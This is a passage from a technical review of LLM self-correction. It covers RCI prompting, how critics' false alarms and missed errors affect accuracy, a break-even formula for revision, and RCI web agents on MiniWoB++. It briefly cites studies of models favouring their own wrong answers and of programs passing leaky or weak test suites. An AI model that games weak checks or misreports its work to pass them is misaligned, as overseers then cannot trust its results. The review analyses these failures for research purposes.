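| Mistral 7B | 55.15% | 55.97% | 55.75% | 56.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.79% | 62.10% | 71.78% | 74.76% |

The table is strong evidence that biased wording does harm, but weaker evidence that neutral wording brings a useful gain. The percentages for GPT-3.5 fit a pool of 3,498 questions, on which the neutral prompts produced 38 more correct answers. Of those 38, 27 came from two small datasets with 297 questions in total, and only one came from CommonSenseQA, which has 1,221 questions. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 gained four correct answers with the neutral prompts and eight with the supposedly biased ones.

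The conflict with Huang and colleagues is also smaller than the two papers' titles suggest. Huang and colleagues' most neutral request lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score on GSM8K by half a point, while Liu and colleagues' neutral prompts raised it by half a point. If both used 200 questions, as the scores imply, each change amounts to a single answer.

Liu and colleagues argue that lowering the temperature removes alarms that are due only to random sampling when the critic gives its verdict. If the critic approves an answer with probability α at temperature 1, it approves it with probability α^(1/T) / (α^(1/T) + (1 − α)^(1/T)) at temperature T. With α = 0.7, it reports a problem 30% of the time at temperature 1 and never at temperature 0. They found that GPT-3.5 lost accuracy as the temperature rose, whereas GPT-4-Turbo hardly did, and they think this is because GPT-3.5 gave its verdict before its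 reasons.

This argument explains some false alarms, but a critic that is more likely to approve a wrong answer than reject it will always miss the error at temperature 0. Huang and colleagues used temperature 0 in their tests of GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, so temperature cannot explain those losses.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit of revision by comparing it to chain-of-thought prompting, since both give the model more reasoning to draw on. When GPT-3.5 answered CommonSenseQA questions without reasoning and then reviewed its answers, giving reasons before each verdict, its score rose from 75.35% to 75.92%, the same score it got by reasoning the first time.

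### Finding an error and correcting it

A loop can fail because the critic does not find the error or because the model cannot fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested finding and fixing errors separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically and closing brackets in the right order. For four of the five kinds, at least three people with no special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly.

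Five models then had to identify the first wrong step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% correct overall. PaLM 2, the only model judging its own work, approved nearly everything when it saw a whole solution at once. It passed at least 84% of the error-free solutions to each kind of puzzle but located no more than 6% of the errors.

Checking each step separately caught more errors but raised more false alarms. On the bracket puzzles, GPT-4 passed 98% of sound solutions when it judged each one as a whole, but located only 7% of errors. When it reasoned about each step separately, it located 44% of errors but passed only 14% of sound solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm. If each step has an independent 5% chance of raising one, a sound solution of 25 steps has a 72% chance of at least one (1 − 0.95^25 ≈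 0.72).

To test correction, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the first mistake was and had it write a different step there and continue. This repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, while restarting from a random step repaired between 5% and 22%. Knowing the location clearly helps, and they conclude that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But most wrong answers stayed wrong even with the location supplied, so the title's claim that LLMs can correct reasoning errors is somewhat overstated.

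A model's own guesses about where it made an error may do more harm than good. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, had three models review their wrong answers to 500 of the harder GSM8K problems, then gave them their own guesses as hints.

| Model | Wrong answers | Detected as wrong | Corrected without a hint | Corrected with the model's own hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 17 | 5 | 8 |
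| GPT-3.5 | 168 | 137 | 45 | 26 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 15 | 43 | 19 |

The hints reduced corrections for GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected three more answers with them, contrary to Li's report that they hurt all three models. Claude 3 Haiku corrected almost three times as many errors as it detected, so at least 28 of the answers it corrected were ones it had approved when asked to judge them. A model can fix an answer by solving the problem again, without identifying the error.

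Li tested GPT-3.5's error detection only on wrong answers, and it detected 82% of them. A critic that called every answer incorrect would have scored 100%. Without a matching test on correct answers, the 82% figure doesn't show whether GPT-3.5 can tell wrong answers from right ones or just tends to call answers wrong.

### Errors in a model's own text

A model may also be worse at criticising its own answer than the same answer from someone else. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. If the model corrects an error only when it is in the user's message, lack of knowledge cannot explain why it leaves the same error in its own reply.

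Tsui defines the blind spot as 1 minus the ratio of the model's success rate on errors in its own text to its success rate on errors in the user's text. A model that recovered from 20% of errors in its own text and 80% in the user's would have a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. The errors ranged from off-by-one slips in trivial questions to faults in long mathematical solutions.

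Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. Models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot or a negative one. Tsui traces the difference to training data: typical collections of example answers contain hardly any passages in which the writer stops and corrects a mistake, while those generated by reasoning models contain many. Training one small model further on 5,306 such examples cut its blind spot by 76%.

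The result only partly applies to RCI. Tsui's models had to interrupt themselves, whereas RCI explicitly asks for a review. The test contained no correct answers, so it cannot show whether "Wait" would also cause false alarms. Planted errors are easier to fix than natural ones. When Tsui put errors that models had actually made into the user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the apparent author was not enough for most natural errors.

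Newer evidence does show that models are biased towards accepting their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models check answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers, after adjustment for each checker's leniency and for the source model and dataset of the answers. Repeating the loop may strengthen the bias. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) found that six earlier models favoured their own output and that self-refinement amplified this preference while making the text more fluent.

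### Critics in 2026

Most of the experiments above used older models. Models tested in 2026 are better critics but still have high error rates, and the balance between false alarms and missed errors depends heavily on the task.

The experiment closest to plain self-review is in Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*. Song planted five errors in each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, probably all written by Claude Opus 4.6. The same model then reviewed them, either in the original conversation or in a new one. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported problems that matched a planted error. The score was 27.1% in the original conversation and 28.6% in a new one, a difference well within chance.

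Two reviews in new conversations together found 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised the figure to 56.7%. That was not significantly better than using the strongest outside reviewer, GPT-5.4, twice, so the gain may come from the reviewer's strength rather than from mixing models. The scores probably overstate false alarms, because any real error that Song had not planted would count as one. The records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files, which left their origin uncertain.

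False-alarm rates are higher when models write programs to do the checking. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote checkers for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the checkers rejected 30% to 79% of valid solutions but accepted only 4% to 21% of invalid ones. The top-ranked model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.1, where 100 is perfect agreement.

Agents that test their own work on a computer show the opposite pattern. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) studied ten agents on command-line tasks. When an agent's checks reported an error, the error was real 93% of the time on average, but many wrong solutions passed the checks. These agents could run commands and read the results, so the accuracy of their error reports is weak evidence about a critic that has only its own text. They probably differ from the written checkers because a program written in advance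 may reject any valid solution that its author did not foresee, whereas an agent checks one particular solution and may never try the case that fails.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a study of flawed test suites, gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro a harder task. They had to distinguish their own wrong programs that had passed weak tests from programs that had passed because they were correct. Given one program of each kind, MiMo-v2.5-Pro would rank them correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 79% for a smaller model's programs, although those were written for a different set of problems. Much of the remaining ability may have come from recognising which tasks had weak tests rather than from spotting faults in particular programs.

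False alarms seem to have become rarer in some models. *A Human-in-the-Loop, LLM-Centered Architecture for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) asked models to look for defects in correct database queries. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reported defects in 47% of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 33%, and o3-mini in none. With only 15 queries, however, the differences were not statistically significant.

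### Is checking easier than solving?

The case for self-criticism relies on Saunders and colleagues' idea that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. This is clearly true for some problems. Finding two factors of 8,633 takes some searching, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication, because the check doesn't repeat the search.

Many questions offer no such shortcut. To check the total income of Valerie's family, a model has to work out the three incomes again, and to check a fact from memory, it has to consult the same memory. In these cases the critic is a second solver. Its false-alarm rate is the chance that it departs from a right answer, and its rate of missed errors is the chance that it repeats a wrong one. A second solver whose mistakes are independent will seldom repeat the first one's, but the same model may often do so when it can see the first answer.

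Some of a model's errors recur when it tries a question again, but how often is uncertain. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) had models answer questions from the American law school admission test five times each. On an official test of 77 questions, the strongest models' few errors recurred in all five attempts, and the paper describes such errors as deterministic. On its larger set of 1,037 questions, however, GPT-5 got about 28 wrong at first, and taking the most common of five answers corrected 18 of them.

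A model can miss an error even when there is a shortcut for finding it. In one of Tyen and colleagues' word-sorting examples, PaLM 2 drops one of four words halfway through, an error that counting the words would reveal. The human annotators found this kind of mistake easy to spot, yet GPT-4 located at most 39% of the errors in word sorting. Supplying the answer may not be enough either. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to find the first error in a student's solution even when given a reference solution.

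The claim therefore assumes that there is a check easier than solving the problem, that the model carries it out when asked for a criticism, and that the check does not repeat the mistake it is meant to catch. It also doesn't account for false alarms. A critic that found every error more easily than it could solve the problem could still be useless if it also reported errors in correct answers.

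## The revision step and repeated rounds: when changes add up to a loss

A critic's mistakes affect the score only through the answers that change. The score stays the same if the critic flags a correct answer but the model reaches the same answer again, or if the critic detects a real error but the new answer is also wrong. Two rates describe the outcome. The right-to-wrong rate, c, is the share of initially correct answers that revision makes wrong. The wrong-to-right rate, w, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes correct.

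### Accuracy after one round

Suppose a share a₀ of the first answers is correct. Revision preserves a share 1 − c of these and corrects a share w of the rest, so the accuracy after one round is

a₁ = a₀(1 − c) + (1 − a₀)w.

The score therefore changes by (1 − a₀)w − a₀c, and revision beats the first answer only if

w/c > a₀/(1 − a₀).

If a model gets half its first answers right, revision raises its accuracy whenever w, the share of wrong answers it corrects, is larger than c, the share of correct answers it makes wrong. At 75% initial accuracy, w must be more than three times c. At 90% it must be more than nine times c, and at 95% more than 19 times, because the model then has 19 correct answers it could lose for every wrong one it could fix.

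If a critic detects 80% of errors and faults 5% of correct answers, and the model fixes half of the detected errors but replaces every wrongly faulted answer with an incorrect one, then w is 40% and c is 5%. At these rates, a model that starts at 75.9% on GSM8K, as GPT-3.5 did in the replication by Huang and colleagues, would gain almost six points. A model that starts at 95.5%, as GPT-4 did, would lose about three points.

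Label stopping sets c to zero, so the formula becomes a₁ = a₀ + (1 − a₀)w.

Strong models may face a second difficulty, because their remaining errors tend to be hard to correct. *Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) reports that GPT-4 corrected 217 of its own 2,696 wrong solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, so w was 8.0%. It corrected 26.9% of GPT-3.5's wrong solutions and 37.5% of LLaMA-2-70B's. The paper suggests that this is because GPT-4 fails on harder questions. With w at 8%, a model that is right 95% of the time would gain from revision only if it spoiled fewer than about one in 240 of its correct answers.

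Li similarly proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. The evidence for this is weaker, because DeepSeek-Chat made so few errors that its lower correction rate could easily be due to chance.

### Measured rates

Papers often report the answers gained and lost as shares of all questions, which can make a revision step look more reliable than it is. Dividing the gains by the share of first answers that were wrong gives w, and dividing the losses by the share that were right gives c. The table shows w and c for two results from Stav and colleagues. BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks. In the SAT puzzles, the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula.

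| | Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, SAT puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| First answers correct | 35.0% | 60.7% |
| Gained, as a share of all questions | 12.75% | 22.6% |
| Lost, as a share of all questions | 13.25% | 0.4% |
| Wrong-to-right rate, w | 19.6% | 57.5% |
| Right-to-wrong rate, c | 37.9% | 0.7% |
| w/c | 0.52 | More than 80 |
| w/c needed to break even | 0.54 | 1.5 |
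| Accuracy after revision | 34.5% | 82.9% |

Claude Haiku spoiled more than a third of its correct answers, but its score barely changed because it corrected almost as many wrong ones. Gemini's percentages are consistent with a set of 234 puzzles, of which it corrected 53 and spoiled one. Gemini probably spoiled so few correct answers because a proposed solution to a SAT puzzle is easy to check.

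When the starting score is low, revision can raise it even while ruining most of the correct answers. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, Claude Haiku changed 77% of its correct answers to wrong ones and corrected only 12% of its wrong answers. Its score still rose from 11.0% to 13.5%, because it had few correct answers to lose. With 200 questions, a gain of that size could be due to chance.

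Huang and colleagues also analyzed how GPT-3.5's answers changed after two rounds. On GSM8K, the model kept its first answer 74.7% of the time. When it changed an answer, it was more likely to replace a correct answer with an incorrect one than the reverse. It changed its answers more often on CommonSenseQA, where accuracy fell much more.

The other GSM8K results allow a rough estimate of the two rates. With labels, two rounds of revision corrected 8.4% of all answers. If the run without labels corrected about as many, it must have spoiled about 9.6%, since the score fell by 1.2 points. Over the two rounds, that puts w at 35% and c at 13%. By this estimate, GPT-3.5 was nearly three times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to spoil a given right one, but with a starting score of 75.9%, it needed a ratio of about 3.2 to break even.

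*MatSciBench* (2025), a benchmark of materials-science questions, ties such losses more directly to the criticism step. Across five models that did not reason at length before answering, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the losses, the main cause was that the model found fault with a correct answer. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones. This order is consistent with the formula, because the models have more correct answers to lose on easy questions.

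### The trade-off between keeping and correcting answers

Yang and colleagues arrive at the same formula by splitting self-correction into two abilities. Their "confidence level" is the chance that a correct answer stays correct, or 1 − c, and their "critique score" is w. They measured both for 11 models. Their prompt is much gentler than the RCI prompt because it only asked the question again, without asking the model to look for problems or write a criticism.

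Here are some of their results on GSM8K, with the confidence level converted to c.

| Model | First answers | After revision | c | w | w/c | w/c needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 61.2% | 60.9% | 4.1% | 5.6% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 5.4 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 7.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 7.5 | 14.6 |
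| Qwen2.5-72B | 95.7% | 95.9% | 0.1% | 7.5% | About 75 | 22.3 |

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4-Turbo have almost the same ratio of w to c, yet GPT-3.5 gained 2.7 points and GPT-4-Turbo lost 1.5 because their initial accuracy differed. Qwen2.5-72B corrected far fewer of its errors than GPT-4-Turbo but still improved slightly, because it hardly ever changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

Yang and colleagues give their main results for three tests, and accuracy rose after the second pass in 24 of 33 combinations of model and test. Many of the gains were under one point. The scores are averages over randomly sampled answers, so part of a gain may come from the second answer being less random than the first. Still, the results count against any general claim that a second pass without feedback lowers accuracy.

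Asking for criticism can reverse such a gain. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B a prompt that encouraged it to find errors, w on GSM8K rose from 44.9% to 47.9%, but c rose from 8.3% to 22.3%. By the formula, accuracy would fall from 71.0% to about 69%, whereas repeating the question had raised it to 78.1%. A prompt that stressed confidence reduced both rates and would give an accuracy of about 76%. Worked examples of keeping a correct answer also lowered both rates, while examples of fixing a wrong one raised them.

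Yang and colleagues then tried to avoid the trade-off by training Llama-2-7B to produce the correct answer when given a question and a proposed answer. When every proposed answer in the training data was wrong, the model learned to reject any answer it was given. On the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ, it corrected 98.9% of its wrong answers but kept only 1.3% of its right ones, so its score fell from 58.8% to 41.5%. When every proposed answer in the training data was right, it learned to change almost nothing.

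Training on a mixture of both kinds worked much better. On BoolQ, revision raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0% for the model trained on the mixture, but only from 63.6% to 63.8% for one trained in the ordinary way. On GSM8K, revision raised the mixture-trained model's accuracy from 36.0% to 44.2%, though ordinary training gave more accurate first answers, at 39.3%. The improvement depends on labelled training data, so it is evidence that a model can learn to revise selectively, but little evidence of what a prompt alone can achieve.

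### Repeated rounds

If c and w stay the same from round to round, the formula for one round also describes every later one:

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ(1 − c) + (1 − aₜ)w.

The score stops moving when losses equal gains, that is, when ac = (1 − a)w. Solving for a gives the limit

L = w/(w + c).

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by 1 − c − w, so after t rounds

aₜ = L + (1 − c − w)ᵗ(a₀ − L).

The starting score doesn't affect the limit, only whether the score approaches it from above or below. This is equivalent to the break-even condition, because w/c exceeds a₀/(1 − a₀) exactly when a₀ is below L. Claude Haiku's rates on BBEH imply a limit of 34.1%, just under its first score of 35.0%. Gemini's rates on the SAT puzzles imply a limit of almost 99%.

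Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who also separated confidence from critique, built a theory around this in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. For eight models on eight datasets, they measured c and w in a single round, used them to predict a curve, and compared it with five actual rounds. They report that the curves match closely.

In one test, Yang and colleagues varied how many of Llama-3-8B's starting answers were correct, from none to all. The scores converged on the same value in every case. This suggests that even a model given only correct answers will revise them until its score falls to its usual level. Yang and colleagues call this limit an upper bound, but that is true only when the model starts below it.

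Their set-up makes constant rates more likely because they showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again, so nothing in the prompt indicated how many rounds had passed. In an RCI loop, the prompt may also contain earlier answers and criticisms.

The two-round experiments by Huang and colleagues, which ask the model for criticism, allow a rougher test. Three successive scores, a₀, a₁ and a₂, are enough to calculate both rates, w and c. Let r be the second change in score divided by the first. Then L = a₀ + (a₁ − a₀)/(1 − r), w = L(1 − r) and c = (1 − L)(1 − r).

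| Model, test and request | Scores after 0, 1 and 2 rounds | Implied c | Implied w | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K, "could be either correct or incorrect" | 62.0, 43.5, 36.5 | 42% | 20% | 32% |
| Llama-2, GSM8K, verify and explain | 62.0, 58.0, 41.5 | Impossible | Impossible | None |
| GPT-4-Turbo, GSM8K, "could be either correct or incorrect" | 91.5, 88.0, 90.0 | 17% | 140% | None |
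| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA, find problems | 75.8, 38.1, 41.8 | 64% | 46% | 41% |

In Llama-2's first series, the score falls sharply and then by less, as the theory predicts. A third round should bring it to about 34%. The fit is weak support for the theory because two free rates can reproduce many sets of three scores exactly. The scores would count against the theory only if the calculation gave an impossible rate.

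GPT-4-Turbo's score fell by 3.5 points and then rose by two. From such a high starting score, constant rates could produce that pattern only if the model corrected 140% of its wrong answers, which is impossible. But the rise amounts to four answers out of 200, so it could be due to chance. Llama-2's second series is a more serious problem for the assumption of constant rates. The model had a net loss of eight correct answers in the first round and 33 in the second, whereas constant rates would have made the second loss smaller.

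GPT-3.5's scores on CommonSenseQA do fit, but only if c and w add up to more than 100%. The factor 1 − c − w is then negative, so the score overshoots its limit before moving partway back. A model with such rates is more likely to be right after revision if it was wrong before than if it was right, which suggests that asking it for problems mostly made it switch options.

The rates might change between rounds. Easy errors tend to disappear first, so those that remain are harder and w falls. The model may also change its least certain correct answers in the first round, which lowers c in later rounds. But w can rise if the first round spoiled many answers that the model can get right. After GPT-4-Turbo's first round, at least seven of its 24 wrong answers had been right at the start, and these may have been easy to recover.

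The average rates can also change even if the rates for each question do not. For example, a model might answer 100 questions of two kinds. On 50 of them, each round corrects half of the wrong answers and spoils no correct ones. On the other 50, each round spoils 10% of the correct answers and corrects no wrong ones. If the model starts with 45 right answers in the first group and 25 in the second, its score is 70%. The first round gains 2.5 answers and loses 2.5 on average, so the formula predicts that the score will stay at 70%. But even though the first round breaks even, later rounds lower the score toward 50%, because the model runs out of errors it can fix and keeps losing answers it can't recover.

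Yang and colleagues acknowledge that real self-correction may be more complex than their theory. They found that the average rates stayed nearly constant for Llama-3-8B, so the rates may change little in some settings. Liu and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5 suggest that the rates can also depend on temperature, so rates measured at one temperature may not hold at another.

### Revision when the criticism is good

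If poor criticism were the only obstacle, a model given an accurate account of its error should nearly always fix it. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models, including Llama 4 Maverick and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Whenever a model answered wrongly, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback on the attempt, using the correct answer and the full worked solution where one existed. A filter masked the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The model then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in the prompt.

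Only wrong answers went back for revision, so c was zero. The scores rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended 15% to 25% below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the valid feedback. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gap was 3% to 8%. No model scored above 20% on an artificial task that applied the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, though the feedback on that task was also less reliable.

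To find out why some problems stayed unsolved, Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. In 62.8% to 100% of the remaining errors, depending on the test, the feedback was clear and accurate but the model failed to act on it. Most of the others came from faulty feedback. The 100% figures include both results on AIME, where few problems can have been left unsolved.

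Detailed feedback still helped a great deal. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, the difference was 10.6 points. A better critic would therefore raise w, but w would stay well below 100%.

The levelling off also conflicts with constant rates. When c is zero, the theory of Yang and colleagues predicts that accuracy will rise to 100%, and they report that it did for their models when they stopped revision at the correct answer. If w stayed at 30%, ten rounds would correct 97% of initial errors. The models tested by Jiang and colleagues instead kept repeating earlier mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, they often stuck to one or two options even after repeated feedback that these were wrong, although trying each option in turn would have found the answer.

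Jiang and colleagues tried to break this pattern by sampling 25 new answers and discarding any the model had already given. Scores improved but remained below the target. Raising the temperature alone did little. They found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, the number of reasoning steps, or how familiar the subject was likely to be from training. Different models also got stuck on different questions. These results make some simple explanations less likely, but the cause is still unknown.

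Small models do considerably worse when they have to write the feedback themselves. *More Yap Less Meaning* tested eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. After a wrong answer, each model saw its own reasoning and the correct answer, wrote a hint that was not supposed to reveal that answer, and then tried again with the hint. Across five sets of arithmetic and reasoning questions, accuracy rose by only 4.4 percentage points on average. For a model that started at 60%, that would mean correcting 11% of its errors.

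Even this figure may overstate the value of the hints, because it compares the second attempt with the first, and a second attempt without a hint might also have corrected some answers. Many hints were too general or contradicted themselves. Longer hints were associated with smaller gains, and in a sample of 100 questions of similar difficulty, long hints were mostly noisy and unsuccessful. Models trained to reason at length gained no more than other models.

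This result seems a reasonable upper bound on self-correction without the answer for models of this size, but the experiment doesn't show whether the models failed to write useful hints or failed to use them. Writing a hint that conceals the answer also differs from pointing out a faulty step, which clearly helped PaLM 2 in the tests by Tyen and colleagues.

How much the content of a criticism matters seems to depend on the task. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly et al. (2025) found that performance on reasoning and planning problems collapsed when models criticised their own answers. Performance improved greatly with an external checker that was always right, and most of the benefit remained when the model was simply prompted again after a rejection. On those problems, a reliable verdict on when to stop helped more than an explanation of the error.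 On AIME, by contrast, Jiang and colleagues found that explanations helped a great deal even when the verdict was already reliable.

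## Agents that criticise their plans before acting

The timing of a revision matters more for an agent that operates a computer than for a model taking a reasoning test, because a wrong click may submit a form or close a window, while a wrong answer can be tried again. Kim and colleagues' agent therefore criticises its plan before acting and revises each command before executing it.

### The computer agent

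MiniWoB++ is a collection of small simulated web tasks, such as clicking a named button, ticking several checkboxes, forwarding an email or solving an equation. In each task, the agent gets a short instruction and a simple page, and it receives a reward if it succeeds. Kim and colleagues tested their agent on 55 of these tasks. The agent read each page as HTML, the code that describes the page, and never saw an image of it. Kim and colleagues left out some tasks, such as booking a flight, because the HTML was too long for the model, and they limited some pages to between three and six emails or posts.

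The agent works out what to do in four steps:

1. It writes a step-by-step plan for the whole task.
2. It goes through one round of explicit RCI, in which it looks for problems with the plan and rewrites it.
3. It drafts the next command from the plan, then uses implicit RCI to fit the command to the current page. If the plan calls for clicking on an email from Bob, the command has to name the element of the page that holds that email.
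4. If the command matches none of the permitted patterns, it rewrites the command up to three times.

Kim and colleagues call these adjustments grounding. Task grounding adjusts the plan, state grounding fits the action to the page, and agent grounding puts the action into a form the system can execute. If the command still has the wrong form after the last rewrite, the attempt fails.

Information from outside the model enters at three of the four steps.

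| Step | Outside information | Whether it helps to judge the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | A few solved examples of the task | No, the examples come before there is a draft |
| Criticising and rewriting the plan | Nothing new | No |
| Fitting the command to the page | The page's HTML, which changes as the agent acts | It can reveal what earlier commands did, but not whether the new one is right |
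| Correcting the form of the command | A notice that the command matches no permitted pattern | Yes, but only its form |

With gpt-3.5-turbo, the agent succeeded in just under 91% of attempts on average and scored perfectly on more than half of the tasks. Using GPT-4 on some of the remaining tasks raised the average to about 94%. This version beat the best earlier systems trained on human demonstrations by 37 percentage points and the best trained by reinforcement learning by 27. It was less than one point ahead of the best systems trained with both, though it needed only a handful of examples per task.

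This is a fairer test than the reasoning experiments in one respect. The reward was used only to score the agent, so nothing like label stopping protected its correct plans from revision. But a success rate near 90% does not show that the agent could correct itself without feedback, because the format check and each new page gave it information from outside the model.

The solved examples also give the agent information it might otherwise have had to discover. In one task, a menu opens only when the mouse hovers over it. Kim and colleagues explained this in the examples, so the agent did not have to discover it by criticising a failed plan. Most importantly, the 91% has no matching baseline. Measuring the value of the criticism would require running the same agent with the same examples, pages and format check, but without having it criticise its plan.

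### Removing one grounding at a time

Kim and colleagues tested their agent on nine tasks, three at each of three levels of difficulty, removing one of its three types of grounding at a time. The agent succeeded less often in each case, and they report that the three types contributed almost equally.

Removing task grounding meant removing the whole planning stage, so the agent chose each action directly from the page. The resulting drop in performance therefore combines the effect of losing the plan with the effect of not criticising it. Losing the plan could account for the whole drop, since a plan also helps the agent track its progress.

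The test of agent grounding is easier to interpret. When Kim and colleagues removed this step, success on the easy tasks fell by 60%, the largest loss they quantified. Agent grounding relies on the format check, so it is the step with the clearest external feedback.

State grounding is better evidence that revision can help without feedback. According to the paper, the model already has the current page when it drafts a command, so the revision step adds a reminder to consider the page but no new facts. Removing this step also lowered success, which suggests that the reminder helped. But the agent may not have needed a second pass. The prompt for the draft mentions only the plan and the task, and one that also mentioned the page might have worked just as well.

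The difficulty levels are rough too, because Kim and colleagues based them on the agent's own success rates. One of the three hard tasks is scored at 56% in the list for this experiment but 76% in the full results, which would have made it a medium task.

### How revision changes a command

The paper gives two examples in which state grounding corrected a mistake. In one, the task was to click the "ok" button, but the plan began by typing unnecessary text. The model drafted the typing command, then replaced it with a click on the button. In the other, the agent had to reply to an email with the text "Vel id at." The draft left out the full stop, and the revised command added it.

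The same step can also do harm. In the click-dialog-2 task, the agent had to click the button labelled "x" in a dialog box. It correctly chose the close button in the title bar in both its plan and its first command. When the model considered the page again, it changed the command to click "OK", but still described this as clicking the button labelled "x". The format check could not catch the error because both commands were well formed.

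Kim and colleagues responded by turning off state grounding for this task, and the agent's final score on it was 100%. They report the change openly, but it means they chose the loop's settings for at least one task after seeing it fail, using feedback that the agent itself never received. This is a mild form of the problem with trying several prompts on a benchmark and keeping the best.

### Varying the number of rounds

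The missing baseline appears in a later paper, *Exposing Limitations of Language Model Agents in Sequential-Task Compositions on the Web* (2023). Furuta, Matsuo and colleagues used the published code and prompts to run the RCI agent on six MiniWoB++ tasks, with zero, one or two rounds of plan criticism and one to four rounds of implicit RCI. The table gives the success rates in percent, with the mean added.

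| Plan criticism | Implicit rounds | Button | Checkboxes | Dialog | Link | Option | Scroll list | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 96 | 82 | 86 | 92.3 |
| None | 2 | 100 | 94 | 100 | 95 | 77 | 86 | 92.0 |
| None | 3 | 100 | 87 | 100 | 98 | 79 | 84 | 91.3 |
| None | 4 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 99 | 87 | 83 | 93.3 |
| One round | 1 | 92 | 96 | 100 | 91 | 41 | 75 | 82.5 |
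| One round | 2 | 84 | 94 | 100 | 91 | 54 | 81 | 84.0 |
| One round | 3 | 87 | 97 | 100 | 89 | 56 | 78 | 84.5 |
| One round | 4 | 88 | 100 | 100 | 88 | 52 | 79 | 84.5 |
| Two rounds | 1 | 93 | 89 | 100 | 95 | 83 | 76 | 89.3 |
| Two rounds | 2 | 86 | 91 | 100 | 91 | 82 | 81 | 88.5 |
| Two rounds | 3 | 87 | 94 | 100 | 91 | 73 | 85 | 88.3 |
| Two rounds | 4 | 87 | 99 | 100 | 87 | 87 | 74 | 89.0 |

Kim and colleagues recommend one round of plan criticism and three implicit rounds. On these six tasks, that setting averaged 84.5% success, compared with 91.3% for the same agent without plan criticism and 88.3% with two rounds. One round of plan criticism lowered success on four tasks, raised it on one and made no difference on the sixth. The agent without plan criticism also had the highest mean success for each of the other numbers of implicit rounds.

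If each figure comes from 100 attempts, as in the main experiments of Furuta and colleagues, the falls for buttons, links and options and the gain for checkboxes are unlikely to be due to chance, but the six-point fall for scroll lists could easily be. More than half of the total loss comes from the option task, in which the agent must select a named option and submit it. Without that task, the means are 93.8% with no plan criticism, 90.2% with one round and 91.4% with two.

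The losses fit the break-even condition for revision. An agent that succeeds 91.3% of the time gains from criticism only if it is more than ten times as likely to repair a given bad plan as to spoil a given good one. On the button task, the agent succeeded every time without criticism, so criticism could only do harm. A plan to click one button also offers little to criticise, but the agent is still told to look for problems.

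On the option task, one round of criticism cut success from 79% to 56%, and a second raised it to 73%. This pattern can't arise if every round repairs the same share of failures and breaks the same share of successes, because the share repaired would have to exceed 100%. The same is true at all four settings of the implicit loop. Perhaps the second round often fixed plans that the first had broken, but the success rates alone can't confirm this.

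Extra implicit rounds made little difference. Without plan criticism, the means stayed between 91.3% and 93.3%, with no steady rise or fall. Kim and colleagues had found three rounds best, but on these six tasks one round did about as well.

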